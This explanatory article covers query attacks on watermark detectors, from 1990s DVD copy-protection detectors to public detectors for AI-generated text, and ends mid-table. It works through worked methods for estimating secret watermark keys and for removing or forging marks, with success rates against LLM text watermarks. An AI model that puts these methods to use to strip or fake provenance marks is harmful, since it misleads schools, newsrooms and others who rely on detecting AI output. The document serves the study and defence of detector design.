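# Watermark detectors and query attacks: why access to the detector is limited

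## What a watermark detector does and what its answers reveal

A digital watermark is a faint signal that somebody adds to an image, a recording or a text so that a program can recognise it later, while people notice nothing. In the 1990s the main use in view was copy prevention. Miller, in *Is Asymmetric Watermarking Necessary or Sufficient?*, describes the plans for DVD video and digital music: recorders would contain a program that looks for the mark, and would refuse to record anything that carried it. Nowadays AI companies mark the output of their models so that others can trace it, and rules in the EU, California and India increasingly require this, as Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) note in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*

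A watermark detector is a program that looks for the mark. It uses a secret key that it shares with the program that embeds the mark. A public detector is one that anyone may use, whether as a device, a website, an API (a channel through which other programs send requests) or published code. A query is one submission to the detector together with the detector's answer. A query attack is any attack that uses information from these answers. Older papers call it an oracle attack.

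### A watermark made of plus and minus ones

The additive scheme that Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) use as their textbook case in *Fraternal Twins* is simple enough to work through with numbers. Take a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, so *n* = 10,000 brightness values on a scale from 0 to 255, each measured from the picture's average. The key is a list of *n* signs *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, each +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin. To embed the mark, add two levels of brightness wherever the sign is plus and subtract two wherever it is minus. To detect it, multiply every pixel *y*ᵢ by its secret sign and add up:

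*S* = *y*₁*w*₁ + *y*₂*w*₂ + … + *y*ₙ*w*ₙ

This sum is the detection score, and the detector returns yes if *S* exceeds a threshold *T*.

In an unmarked picture the signs are unrelated to the pixels, so the terms mostly cancel. If pixels typically lie 20 levels from the average, the score varies around zero with a standard deviation of 20 × √10,000 = 2,000. Embedding adds 2 to every term, since *w*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ is always 1, and so raises the score by 20,000. With a threshold of 9,500, an unmarked picture exceeds the threshold about once in a million times, which is the false positive rate, and a marked picture falls short of it less than once in ten million. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, set the same one-in-a-million rate for their comparison of image watermarks. Milis and colleagues, who work with text, accept one in a thousand.

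Every possible picture can be treated as a point in a space with *n* dimensions. The points where the score equals the threshold form the decision boundary, with yes on one side and no on the other. For this detector, the boundary is flat and the list of signs gives the direction perpendicular to it, so finding the boundary's orientation is the same as finding the key. Detectors built from neural networks have more irregular boundaries.

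### Surviving accidents and surviving attackers

A watermark is robust if it survives ordinary processing such as compression, resizing and sharpening. Security concerns deliberate attempts to defeat the mark. Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005), in *Watermarking Security Part One*, adopt Ton Kalker's definition, under which a watermark is secure if unauthorised users cannot remove, read or write the hidden message. They add that intention alone does not separate the two properties, because someone may compress a picture to remove the mark, so they count ordinary processing under robustness whatever its motive.

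The toy watermark is robust, but it has no security once the signs are known. An attacker who knows them can lower the score from 20,000 to 9,500 by shifting each pixel 1.05 levels against its sign, about half of what the embedder added. Without the signs, an attacker can only add noise. Noise of *b* levels per pixel, with random signs, typically moves the score by 100*b*, up as often as down. To have even a one-in-six chance of success, the noise must be about 105 levels, which leaves little of the picture intact. That is √*n* times the shift needed by an attacker who knows the signs, so the gap widens as pictures get larger.

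Enough noise erases any mark, so a removal attack must make the detector return no while keeping the content usable. The distortion budget is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, researchers usually state it as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where higher means closer to the starting picture. Gesny and Giboulot embed all their marks at 42 decibels, which is a typical change of two levels in 255, the same strength as the toy mark. Six decibels less means a change twice as large. In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) judge an attacker by how much better the attack performs than random noise on a comparable budget.

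In forgery, by contrast, the attacker gets a yes for content that the watermark's owner did not produce. For example, Milis and colleagues describe inserting a name into a defamatory sentence so that an AI provider is blamed for it. In the toy scheme, a forger who knows the signs needs to shift each pixel by only 0.95 levels. A forger who knows nothing about the watermark but can query freely can submit unmarked items until one is a false positive, which takes about a thousand tries if the false positive rate is one in a thousand.

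### How much the attacker gets to see

Researchers classify attackers by what they can get from the detector. With no-box access, the attacker has no detector to query. With black-box access, the attacker gets only a yes or no. Some detectors return a score for the whole submission, which Milis and colleagues call gray-box access. With white-box access, the attacker can see the entire detector, or scores detailed enough to show what each part of the content contributes to the result.

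Milis and colleagues measured the difference on texts generated by a language model. One of the watermarks they tested, Gumbel-max, uses the key to give every candidate word a pseudo-random number and steers the model towards words with high numbers. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against its single-key version when the attacker either had another model rephrase the text or replaced a tenth of the words.

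| Access | What comes back | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by word edits | Forgery by word edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-box | nothing | 70.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Black-box | yes or no | 81.4% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| White-box | a score for each token (word or part of a word) | 99.9% | 72.2% | 56.3% |

Rephrasing usually works without access to a detector, so a yes-or-no answer adds little. Attacks that make only small edits depend almost entirely on detailed scores. A single score for the whole text is nearly as useful as seeing every word's score, because an attacker can remove one word and work out its contribution from the change in the score. The toy detector would be just as exposed if it returned *S* itself. An attacker could raise one pixel and learn its secret sign from whether the sum rose or fell, even far from the boundary.

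### Two uses of a yes or a no

The simpler use of a bare yes-or-no answer is to tell an attacker when to stop editing. The attacker can make small edits, query the detector after each one, and stop at the first no, whereas without a detector they would have to guess how much editing is enough and would tend to overdo it. In the black-box rephrasing attack by Milis and colleagues, the attacker tries increasingly random rewrites, using one query for each, and keeps the first that isn't flagged. Across the four watermarks they tested, this modestly lowered the average distortion, from 0.054 to 0.046 on their scale of lost similarity. The attacker learns nothing that helps with the next text.

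An answer can also reveal part of the secret. Suppose the attacker has degraded a marked toy picture until its score is less than five points above the threshold, then raises one pixel by five levels. That pixel's sign is minus if the answer changes to no and plus if it stays yes. Attacks that estimate a watermark through such small changes near the boundary are called sensitivity attacks. The attacker can use what they learn on every other picture with the same key, and can also use it to forge the mark. Quiring and colleagues therefore reserve "oracle attack" for editing until the mark is gone and "watermark estimation" for recovering the pattern.

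How useful measurement is depends on the scheme. It is very useful in the toy scheme because pixel 57 has the same sign in every picture. The text watermarks in the table above compute new secret numbers for each word from the key and the words just before it, so what an attacker learns about one word in one sentence is mostly useless elsewhere. Milis and colleagues use the yes-or-no answer only to decide when to stop.

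An attacker can also learn more from the same number of queries by waiting for each answer before choosing the next query. Queries chosen this way are called adaptive, while batched queries are all fixed in advance and submitted together. To find where a line through the space of pictures crosses the boundary, to one part in 1,024, an attacker needs ten adaptive queries, each halving the remaining stretch, or a batch of 1,023 evenly spaced ones. But public APIs usually limit the number of queries per account, and Lee and Chang point out that an attacker can spread a batch over many accounts, whereas each adaptive query must wait for the previous answer. An attacker can also mix the two. Against the toy detector, a dozen or so adaptive queries reach the boundary, and the 10,000 single-pixel tests that follow can be batched because they do not depend on each other. At 100 queries a day per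 account, those tests would take one account over three months and a hundred accounts one day.

### One bit per answer

Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, observed that each experiment with a public detector reveals up to one bit about the watermark. This sets a minimum on the number of queries an attacker needs to find the key reliably. After *q* queries, the attacker has received one of at most 2^*q* possible strings of answers. Even if each query depends on earlier answers, the attacker makes one guess at the key for each string, so there are at most 2^*q* different guesses. If the key consists of *n* independent coin tosses, there are 2^*n* equally likely keys, and the chance of guessing the right one is at most 2^(*q*−*n*). For the toy detector, an attacker who makes 9,990 queries has less than a one in a thousand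 chance of getting every sign right. Being certain of all *n* signs takes at least *n* queries.

A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker at most one bit of information, and it gives a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the attacker can predict the answer with 99% confidence, it gives about 0.08 of a bit on average. Asking about the untouched marked picture gives nothing, because the attacker already knows the answer will be yes. This is why attackers are interested in pictures near the boundary between yes and no, where they can't predict the answer.

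Known attacks on simple detectors come close to the minimum number of queries. In *New sensitivity analysis attack*, El Choubassi and Moulin (2005) estimate the watermark in at most *n* + 1 operations for a signal of dimension *n*. Cayre and colleagues put the number of tries at around *n* for spread-spectrum marks, the family that includes the toy example, and at around *n*² for the asymmetric schemes then known, in which the embedder and detector use different keys. For a signal of 10,000 samples, that means around 10,000 tries for spread-spectrum marks and around 100 million for the asymmetric schemes. Cayre and colleagues propose defining a watermark's security level as the number of observations an attacker needs to estimate the key.

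None of this protects against removal to the same degree, because an attacker needs only a rough idea of the key. Suppose an attacker has guessed three quarters of the toy signs correctly but doesn't know which ones. Shifting every pixel against its guessed sign still lowers the score, at half the full rate, so the attacker needs a shift of 2.1 levels per pixel instead of 1.05. With 60% correct, the shift needed is 5.25 levels, which is coarser but still acceptable to many attackers. According to information theory, it takes at least about 1,900 queries to guess 75% of the signs correctly and about 290 to guess 60%, though a real attack may need many more.

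An attacker may also search for a similar picture that the detector classifies as unmarked, without trying to learn the key. Gesny and Giboulot tested a black-box attack of this kind on pictures of more than a million pixels, with a limit of 2,000 queries per picture. They erased the marks of two neural-network schemes, VideoSeal and TrustMark, within that limit by searching only the lowest 1.25% of spatial frequencies.

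### The price of letting people ask

A provenance mark does little good if the people who receive the content cannot check for it. Kalker, Linnartz and Van Dijk (1998), in *Watermark estimation through detector analysis*, wanted a mark that is easy to detect electronically but that nobody can remove without great loss of quality unless they know a secret. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2006) rated systems in which the owner scans broadcasts and downloads for the mark well above those in which consumer devices check for it, because the devices invite reverse engineering and oracle attacks. An owner who scans in private does not have to give anyone else access to the detector. A school or newsroom that wants to know whether a text came from a chatbot has to use somebody's detector, and any service that answers the school may also be answering an attacker. Lee and Chang still expect publicly accessible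 detectors to become the norm, and cite moves in that direction by Google and Anthropic.

How much detector queries help an attacker is less settled than the older literature suggests. Miller wrote that access to a detector significantly simplifies removal for any known watermarking system. Milis and colleagues in effect argue that a yes-or-no detector makes removing a text watermark only a little easier, because plain rephrasing already strips it. Their argument is weaker where removing the mark without a detector takes a lot of work, as it does with the toy mark.

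A detector's answers can reveal information about the key even if the key itself is kept secret. Cryptographers have assumed since Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 that the opponent knows the method and lacks only the key, and a provider can lock the key in a server or a chip. But the answers must still depend on the key to be useful to honest users. *Security of Watermarking Schemes Against Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, a thesis from the University of Illinois, therefore treats detector design as a trade-off between reliability and security against such attacks.

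Miller's objection applies even if the key never leaks. He considers schemes in which the embedder and the detector use different keys, so that even complete knowledge of the detector does not disclose the embedding key. In one of them, the embedder adds a secret pattern from a family fixed by a public matrix, and the detector checks whether any member of the family is present without revealing which. An attacker who has the matrix does not need to know which pattern was added. They can compute the shape of the region where the detector reports no watermark and move the picture to the nearest point inside it. In Miller's illustration, the result is closer to the original than the marked picture was. He concludes that a public detector is safe only if the nearest unmarked point is usually too far from the original to be useful, or if finding a near one is computationally infeasible. The toy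 detector meets neither condition, because there are unmarked pictures 1.05 levels per pixel away and about ten thousand queries are enough to find one.

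## The first query attacks, on copy-protection detectors

In May 1997, a working group set up to protect DVDs from copying invited companies to propose a watermark. Linnartz, of Philips Research, explains in *The "Ticket" Concept for Copy Control Based on Embedded Signalling* why encryption was not enough. Films on DVD were encrypted, and the drives kept the keys where an ordinary copier couldn't reach them. But every player had to turn the film into an analogue signal for the television, and anyone could digitise that signal and record it unencrypted. The protection then in use for analogue signals spoiled recordings on most VHS machines but did not protect the RGB outputs of computers and European televisions. An older system sent permission to copy as two bits alongside the video, and hackers could easily flip them. A watermark is part of the picture, so it could survive transmission over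 an analogue cable.

Under the plan, every compliant recorder would contain a detector and would not copy marked films. The companies that submitted designs included Hitachi, HP, IBM, NEC, Philips, Pioneer and Sony. Their detectors had to go into millions of cheap devices, so the working group hoped for a circuit of a few thousand logic gates, though most engineers thought it would take tens of thousands. The detector had to give a result within ten seconds and almost never raise a false alarm, which would stop people from copying their own home videos. These requirements favoured simple detectors like the one in the toy scheme.

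A detector in the recorder alone would not stop a determined pirate, who could rewire their own machine to ignore the mark. But pirates can't easily rewire their customers' players, so the proposals added playback control, in which players also check for the mark and won't play marked films from recordable discs. Anyone who wanted to sell copies would then have to remove the mark from the film itself, and could use an ordinary player to test whether they had succeeded.

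According to Linnartz, the industry needed a form of public-key watermarking, in which consumer devices can read the mark without revealing how to erase it. Nobody had found such a scheme. The working group planned to put the detector in a tamper-resistant part of the chip that controls the drive.

### Why a locked chip was not enough

Ingemar Cox, of NEC, and Linnartz had already described the weakness in a 1997 conference paper, *Public Watermarks and Resistance to Tampering*. They returned to it in a 1998 journal article, *Some General Methods for Tampering with Watermarks*. The attack they describe doesn't require opening the chip. The owner of a recorder can feed it any picture and see whether it records. If the owner gradually changes a picture it won't record into one it will, the result must switch at some point. At that point a tiny alteration is enough to switch the result, and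 whether a particular alteration does so depends on the secret pattern. The owner can therefore work out the pattern by trying small alterations, and then subtract it from the film.

Kalker and colleagues generalized this by asking whether anyone could deduce the secret inside a publicly available, sealed detector from how it behaves, and how much work that would take. They studied this for a large class of watermarking schemes, building on earlier work at Philips. The amount of work matters because a film studio would worry about an attack that needs ten thousand queries but not one that needs a billion.

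The people who found the attack were also designing the systems it threatened. Linnartz mentions it in his account of the Philips proposal, but assumes for the rest of the paper that there is a watermark consumer devices can check but not erase. His proposal for managing permissions depends on that assumption. Freedom to Tinker later noted that every use of watermarks for copy protection seems to fall into the categories it describes as weak.

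### The attack on four numbers

The sensitivity attack is easiest to follow on content with only four samples. Suppose the secret is (+1, −1, +1, +1) and the marked content is (12, 5, 9, 8). The detector multiplies each sample by its secret sign and adds the results, so the score is 12 − 5 + 9 + 8 = 24. It outputs yes if the score is at least 20. The attacker knows the content and sees the outputs, but doesn't know the secret or the scores.

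To find the decision boundary, the attacker first lowers the first sample one step at a time. The answer stays yes at 11, 10, 9 and 8 but changes to no at 7, so (8, 5, 9, 8) is as close to the boundary as the attacker can get with whole numbers. From there, the attacker adds 1 to each sample in turn, restoring its value before changing the next.

| Submitted content | Hidden score | Answer | What the attacker learns |
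|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 5, 9, 8) | 20 | yes | this is the boundary |
| (9, 5, 9, 8) | 21 | yes | first sign is + |
| (8, 6, 9, 8) | 19 | no | second sign is − |
| (8, 5, 10, 8) | 21 | yes | third sign is + |
| (8, 5, 9, 9) | 21 | yes | fourth sign is + |

Each answer gives one sign because any drop from the starting score takes it below 20, and raising a sample lowers the score only if its sign is minus. The first of these tests was unnecessary, since the attacker had already submitted (9, 5, 9, 8) on the way down.

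The attacker goes back to the original content, because the boundary version was only for measurement and may look terrible. Subtracting the secret once gives (11, 6, 8, 7), which scores exactly 20, so the detector still detects the mark. Subtracting it twice gives (10, 7, 7, 6), which scores 16, so it no longer does. Learning the signs took eight different queries, and checking the two subtractions took two more.

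Random noise of the same size does much worse. Suppose an attacker without a detector moves each sample by two, choosing up or down by coin toss. Of the 16 equally likely combinations, only the one that opposes all four secret signs removes the mark, so the attacker succeeds one time in 16. Even three correct guesses out of four leave the score at 20.

With four samples, someone who can query the detector could keep trying random noise until some of it removed the mark, but this quickly becomes hopeless as the number of samples grows. In the 10,000-pixel toy picture, noise as strong as the shift that removes the mark typically moves the score by only about a hundredth of the required 10,500 points.

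Lowering a single pixel usually won't bring a large picture to the boundary. The attacker can instead fade the whole picture towards a uniform grey, which shrinks the score in proportion. The toy picture would cross its threshold at 47.5% of its original contrast, and about a dozen queries would locate this point closely enough. Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2017) explain in *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* that the one-at-a-time tests that follow give the direction perpendicular to the boundary. They call the sensitivity attack the most popular of the oracle attacks and use DVD copy protection as their example of where it applies.

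### Why the cost grows only linearly

The detector's score is a sum with one term per sample. If the attacker changes a single sample, the score changes by an amount that depends only on that sample's secret sign. The attacker can therefore find each sign with one query, so a picture with twice as many samples takes about twice as many queries. The search for the boundary adds only a few more queries.

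Venkatesan and Jakubowski (2005), in *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking*, describe a variant that finds several signs at once but takes far more queries. The attacker picks *k* of the coefficients that describe an image's frequencies, sets each to a large positive or negative value and sets all the others to zero. The attacker then tries every combination of signs and notes which ones the detector accepts. There is no need to find the boundary first, but testing *k* signs takes 2^*k* queries. Ten signs take 1,024 queries, compared with ten for an attacker who starts at the boundary. When Venkatesan and Jakubowski tried the variant on their own scheme, they got accurate signs by starting with two or three coefficients at a time, using a detector that also returned the strength of the match.

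Cayre and colleagues note that a watermark designer would like the attack to need so many queries that it takes too long. This is difficult because the number of queries grows linearly, by just one for each extra sample in the watermark. By contrast, each extra bit in the key of a cipher doubles the time it takes to try every key, so a designer can put that attack out of reach with almost no burden on honest users. At the ten seconds per answer that the DVD group allowed, 10,000 queries would take a single recorder about 28 hours. If the pattern had a separate sign for every pixel of a 720 by 480 video frame, the attack would take 40 days, or four days with ten recorders. Venkatesan and Jakubowski suggest building a delay into the detector, for example a tenth of a second per guess, but this would add only 17 minutes to an attack with 10,000 queries.

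An attacker can also nudge all the samples at once and rely on averages. In their 2005 paper, El Choubassi and Moulin used the law of large numbers, which concerns averages over many random trials, to prove that one of Kalker's algorithms converges. On the toy picture, the attacker would take the boundary version, move every pixel one level up or down at random, and record the answer. After a yes, about 50.4% of the moves will typically have agreed with the secret signs, and after a no, about 49.6%. A single answer reveals almost nothing about any one pixel, but over thousands of trials, upward moves of a plus pixel coincide with a yes more often than with a no.

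Getting 99% of the signs right with random patterns takes about 85,000 queries, compared with 9,800 if the attacker tests one pixel at a time and guesses the last few. But the attacker doesn't need to be as close to the boundary, because each random pattern typically moves the score by 100 points, while changing a single pixel moves it by one. In *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, El Choubassi and Moulin compare the two kinds of test signal for an attacker who measures the score through repeated queries. For the same number of measurements, changing one sample at a time gives estimates at least as accurate as changing them all at once, because the other samples don't interfere.

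### Stopping early

An attacker who only wants to remove the mark can stop well before learning every sign. Testing pixels one at a time also helps here, because the attacker knows which signs they have learned and can leave the other pixels alone. To remove the toy mark with *k* known signs, they must get the whole drop of 10,500 points from *k* pixels, so each of those pixels must move by 10,500/*k* levels. The root-mean-square change over the whole picture, which PSNR is based on, is 105/√*k* levels.

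| Signs learned | Shift of each of those pixels | Typical change over the whole picture | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 levels | 10.5 levels | 27.7 dB |
| 1,000 | 10.5 levels | 3.3 levels | 37.7 dB |
| 2,500 | 4.2 levels | 2.1 levels | 41.7 dB |
| 10,000 | 1.05 levels | 1.05 levels | 47.7 dB |

After 2,500 queries, a quarter of the full number, removing the mark changes the picture about as much as embedding it did. The first few hundred queries bring most of the improvement over random noise. PSNR understates the visible damage in the top row, where a hundred pixels would stand out as bright or dark specks, but an attacker could make them harder to see by choosing pixels in busy parts of the picture.

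Even if the attacker stops early, the number of queries grows with the size of the picture, because success depends on the fraction of signs the attacker knows. If a picture has ten times as many pixels and the threshold is raised in proportion, learning a quarter of the signs takes ten times as many queries. Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007) report in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System* that stopping early also works for an attack that assumes no knowledge of the detector's form. Measuring only some of the components was enough to produce high-quality images without the mark, and an attacker can stop as soon as the result looks good enough.

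### Solving for the watermark in one pass

When a watermark varies in strength from sample to sample, as real ones often do, the attacker has to find out how much each sample contributes to the score as well as its sign. El Choubassi and Moulin designed their 2005 attack for this more general problem. It calculates the watermark directly from the geometry of the boundary instead of improving a guess over many rounds. It takes at most *n* + 1 operations, because the attacker needs one starting point on the boundary and one measurement for each dimension.

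The four-sample example shows how such a measurement can work. Suppose the attacker knows that the threshold is 20 and has found the boundary point (8, 5, 9, 8), but doesn't know how strongly the second sample counts. They raise that sample by 5, to get (8, 10, 9, 8), and the answer changes to no. They then scale up all four values together until the answer returns to yes, at a factor of 4/3. The score before scaling must have been 20 ÷ (4/3) = 15. Raising the sample by 5 therefore lowered the score by 5, so the second entry of the secret is −1. If the entry had been −0.6, the score would have fallen to 17 and the factor would have been 20/17.

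Finding that factor takes several queries, so one "operation" can require more than one yes-or-no answer. In the paper on detection-estimation games, El Choubassi and Moulin count measurements and queries separately. Each measurement is a search of *K* steps with one query per step, so *L* measurements take *K* × *L* queries. If the attacker halves the interval at each step, the precision doubles until the rounding and noise of a real device make further steps pointless. An interval a thousand times wider than the noise needs about ten steps, plus a few to spare. Ten steps for each of 10,000 samples would take 100,000 queries. This is ten times as many as finding the signs alone, but the number still grows linearly with *n*.

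The attack also works on detectors whose boundary isn't flat. One common type uses normalised correlation, which divides the score by the overall size of the content so that turning up the contrast makes no difference. Its boundary is a cone around the direction of the watermark. The simple nudging attack can get a sign wrong on this type of detector. For example, with the same secret as before, the content (20, 5, 9, 8) has a normalised score of 0.670, where 1 is a perfect match. Raising the first sample to 21 lowers the score to 0.668, because the size of the content grows proportionally more than the match does. An attacker who read the detector's answer naively would record a minus, although the secret sign is plus.

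An attacker who knows the formula can correct for this. At any point on the boundary, the plain score equals the threshold multiplied by the size of the content and the size of the watermark. The attacker can calculate the size of the content, so each boundary point gives a linear equation for the watermark's direction. With *n* independent equations, they can solve for all *n* entries. Miller adds that once an attacker has the reference pattern, simple attacks also defeat two more complex detection methods, normalised correlation and phase-only correlation.

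The journal version, El Choubassi and Moulin (2007), *Noniterative Algorithms for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, extends the method to maximum-likelihood detectors, which use a statistical model of images to compare how probable the content would be with and without the mark. In the paper's model, sample *x*ᵢ with watermark value *w*ᵢ adds an amount proportional to |*x*ᵢ|^*μ* − |*x*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ|^*μ* to the score. If the exponent *μ* is 2, this equals 2*x*ᵢ*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ², which is the toy detector's score doubled, minus a constant. An exponent of 1 or less fits the frequency coefficients of real images better, and the effect of changing a sample then depends heavily on its starting value. With *μ* = 1 and *w*ᵢ = 1, raising a sample from 0 to 1 changes the score, but raising it from 8 to 9 doesn't. El Choubassi and Moulin calculate that, for exponents between 0.5 and 1, the most informative value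 to test is zero. The score is still a sum of separate terms, so an attacker who knows the formula can find one watermark value at a time.

El Choubassi and Moulin (2006), in *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness*, state that for a wide class of detectors, the number of detector operations an attack needs is generally linear in the size of the signal. An attacker who has the detector as software can run the whole attack on one ordinary computer. Each detection takes a number of steps proportional to *n*, so the attack takes time proportional to *n*², or on the order of a hundred million steps for the toy picture and a trillion for a picture of a million pixels.

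These attacks assume that the embedder adds the watermark to the content and that the attacker can query the detector without limit. The attacker must also know the detector's formula and threshold, though not the watermark. This is a reasonable assumption for mass-produced recorders, since somebody could take one apart. The 2007 paper relaxes this assumption by including detectors whose formula the attacker only partly knows. It also covers detectors that accept only certain inputs, such as a video device that can't take pixel values outside a fixed range. In later attacks, the attacker doesn't need to know the formula.

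The calculations also depend on the detector always giving the same answer for the same content. In 1998, Linnartz and van Dijk had already proposed making the answers near the boundary partly random to reduce the leak by orders of magnitude.

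## Detectors that randomise their answers or look for attackers

Linnartz and van Dijk replaced the detector's single threshold with two. The detector answers no when the score is below the lower threshold *A* and yes when it is above the upper threshold *B*. Between them, it answers at random, with a chance of yes that rises smoothly with the score. They expected this to reduce the information each answer leaks, in bits, by orders of magnitude.

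A Philips patent on the idea, by Linnartz, Maes and colleagues (2002) and catalogued under the unrelated title *Device for optically scanning a record carrier*, explains why the chance should rise gradually. If the detector tossed a fair coin throughout the band, an attacker slowly degrading a marked picture would get the first no soon after crossing *B*, and so would know where the band begins. The simplest remedy is a straight line:

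Pr(yes) = (*S* − *A*) / (*B* − *A*)

The inventors preferred an S-shaped curve, which makes surprising answers rarer still near the two edges.

The band makes the detector somewhat less reliable. Suppose the toy detector keeps its threshold of 9,500 as *B* and puts *A* at 7,500. It misses no more marks than before, but its false positive rate rises from one in a million to about one in 48,000. Putting the band above the old threshold, from 9,500 to 11,500, does not raise the false positive rate, but the detector then misses an undamaged mark about once in 440,000 times, up from less than once in ten million. A designer can accept either increase in errors if the scores of marked and unmarked pictures are far enough apart.

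### Averaging out the coin toss

An attacker can still find a pixel's secret sign by repeating the test. Suppose a toy picture is in the middle of the band, and the attacker knows that its chance of a yes is 0.50. Raising one pixel by 20 levels moves the score by 20 points, a hundredth of the band's width, so the chance becomes 0.51 if the sign is plus and 0.49 if it is minus. After *N* repeats, the standard error of the observed share of yes answers is 0.5/√*N*. With 10,000 repeats, this is 0.005, half the shift of 0.01, so the attacker gets the sign right about 98% of the time.

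Doing this for all 10,000 pixels takes 100 million queries, compared with 10,000 against a sharp threshold. Each answer carries about 0.0003 of a bit, so the claim that the work increases by orders of magnitude holds for this attacker. At ten seconds per answer, a single DVD recorder would need 32 years. But if the band stays the same width, the number of queries grows only linearly with the number of pixels, an objection Mansour and Tewfik make in *Secure Detection of Public Watermarks with Fractal Decision Boundaries*.

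The multiplier also depends on how much the attacker changes the pixel. A change of 100 levels shifts the chance by 0.05, so 400 repeats are enough, or 4 million queries in all.

Changing every pixel at once takes far fewer queries. If the attacker moves each pixel up or down at random by 20 levels, the score typically moves by 2,000 points, the full width of the band. The detector then gives a definite answer except in the roughly 38% of cases where the score lands inside the band. Learning 99% of the signs this way takes about 92,000 queries, compared with 85,000 for the same method without a band. Single-pixel tests work better against a sharp threshold, but here the coin toss hides a 20-point change while having little effect on a 2,000-point one. Each answer about a strong random pattern reveals roughly 0.7 of a bit, so most of the promised reduction is lost.

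### Giving the same picture the same answer

Linnartz, Maes and colleagues realised that an attacker could find where in the band a picture lies by repeating a query, so they proposed computing the random number from the picture itself. A hundred submissions of one picture then all get the same answer, instead of perhaps 90 yeses and 10 noes, and the attacker can't tell whether the chance of that answer was 90% or 50%.

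Both functions suggested in the patent have weaknesses. One adds up all the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. An attacker who knows this can raise one pixel by one level and lower another by one, which leaves the sum, and therefore the random number, unchanged. The detector again has one sharp threshold for all pictures with that sum, so the ordinary sensitivity attack works.

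The other suggestion is to use the detection score as the seed, which makes the answer a fixed function of the score. In the toy scheme, raising any plus pixel by one level changes the score from *S* to *S* + 1, and raising any minus pixel changes it to *S* − 1. Once the attacker finds a picture for which those two scores give different answers, they can sort all 10,000 pixels into two groups with one query per pixel, and one more test shows which group is plus.

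A cryptographic hash with a secret key avoids both problems, because even the smallest change to the picture produces a new random draw. It doesn't protect against the random-pattern attack, because that attack never submits the same picture twice.

Fixing the answer for each picture also helps a pirate who only wants one copy that plays everywhere. The pirate can submit slightly different versions of a picture in the band until the detector answers no for one of them. Every player with the same key will also answer no for that version, whereas players that answered at random each time would sometimes refuse to play it.

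*Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018) describes the general weakness of randomised detectors. An attacker can work with a surrogate boundary, the set of inputs for which the probability of a "yes" has a chosen value, such as one half. This boundary stays fixed even though the individual answers are random.

### Medians and crooked boundaries

Venkatesan and Jakubowski's detector draws many random subsets of the marked coefficients, calculates a correlation for each and returns the median. In their experiments it used 500 subsets, each holding 1.25% of the coefficients.

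They tested it against their own attack, which guesses the signs of a few exaggerated coefficients at a time. When ten guesses were all correct, the average over the subsets was high enough to count as a watermark, so the attacker would have learned from it that the guesses were right. The median stayed close to zero because about 88% of the subsets contain none of the ten coefficients. With 32 correct guesses, the median reached the edge of detection, and complete success took between 64 and 128 correct guesses. Trying every combination of even 32 signs would take 4.3 billion queries.

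That result is strong against an attacker who guesses a few coefficients at a time. But a median only ignores outliers, and a moderate change to every coefficient doesn't produce any. Since the detector can draw new subsets for each query, its answers near the threshold are random, much as they are in Linnartz and van Dijk's band. If the toy detector took the median of 500 subsets of 125 pixels, the attack with random 20-level patterns would need roughly 110,000 queries instead of 85,000. Quiring and colleagues list the surrogate boundary as a weakness of this defence too.

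Mansour and Tewfik wanted a detector with no randomness in its answers and a boundary too irregular to estimate. They start from the usual flat boundary and replace each straight piece with a zigzag, then each piece of the zigzag with a smaller zigzag, and so on, which produces a fractal, a shape with detail at every scale. Doing this in thousands of dimensions is impractical, so they propose calculating just two scores, one from the even-numbered samples and one from the odd-numbered samples. The two scores place each picture on a plane, with unmarked pictures clustered around (0, 0) and marked ones around (1, 1), and a secret crooked line runs between the clusters.

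Mansour and Tewfik found that honest users still get detection close to that of the best possible detector, especially when the zigzags are small, although some pictures need a slightly stronger watermark. They argue that the sensitivity attack fails because it measures the slope of the boundary, and a fractal has no slope at any point. An attacker would have to approximate the curve numerically, which would take several orders of magnitude more work.

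Tondi and colleagues answer that the attacker can use the envelope of the boundary, a smooth outline around the zigzags. The attacker then has to change the picture a little more than strictly necessary.

The two-score shortcut has a worse problem when the watermark consists of plus and minus ones. Raising an even-numbered pixel by one level always moves the first score up or down by the same amount. If the attacker finds a picture for which the step up and the step down give different answers, one query per pixel sorts all the even-numbered pixels by sign. The same method works for the odd-numbered ones. The attacker doesn't need the slope of the boundary, so the attack again takes about one query per pixel.

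Many of these attacks use test pictures that nobody would mistake for a photograph. Quiring and colleagues built a detector that exploits this by combining the usual watermark test with a model of what plausible versions of the picture look like. It gives a reliable answer only for inputs that fit the model, so an attacker looking for the boundary has to use plausible pictures, which rules out grey images and extreme pixel values. The team borrowed the idea from work on protecting malware classifiers and found that it hindered a query attack.

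### The exchange rate between reliability and security

In 2006, El Choubassi and Moulin proposed a randomised detector, which they stated resists query attacks better but detects watermarks less reliably. In a later paper on detection-estimation games, they calculated how much reliability a designer has to give up.

They measure reliability by an error exponent *β*, where the chance of a wrong decision on a signal of *n* samples is at most *e*^(−*nβ*). They measure security by the Fisher information *J*, which limits how accurate any estimate can be. If the attacker takes a large number *ρ* of measurements per sample, the variance of the estimated watermark is at least about 1/(*ρJ*). This limit doesn't depend on which attacks are already known. The designer chooses and publishes the detection formula first, and the attacker responds with the most informative test signals. The designer therefore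 looks for the formula that minimises the attacker's best *J* while keeping *β* above a set minimum.

One example is a detector for image coefficients whose statistics follow a curve with exponent 0.6. The most reliable detector uses that exponent in its formula, but its score then changes very steeply around zero, which is the attacker's best test value. A detector that deliberately assumes a higher exponent has a score that changes less steeply there.

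| Exponent the detector assumes | Error exponent *β* | Attacker's information *J* | Measurements for the same accuracy |
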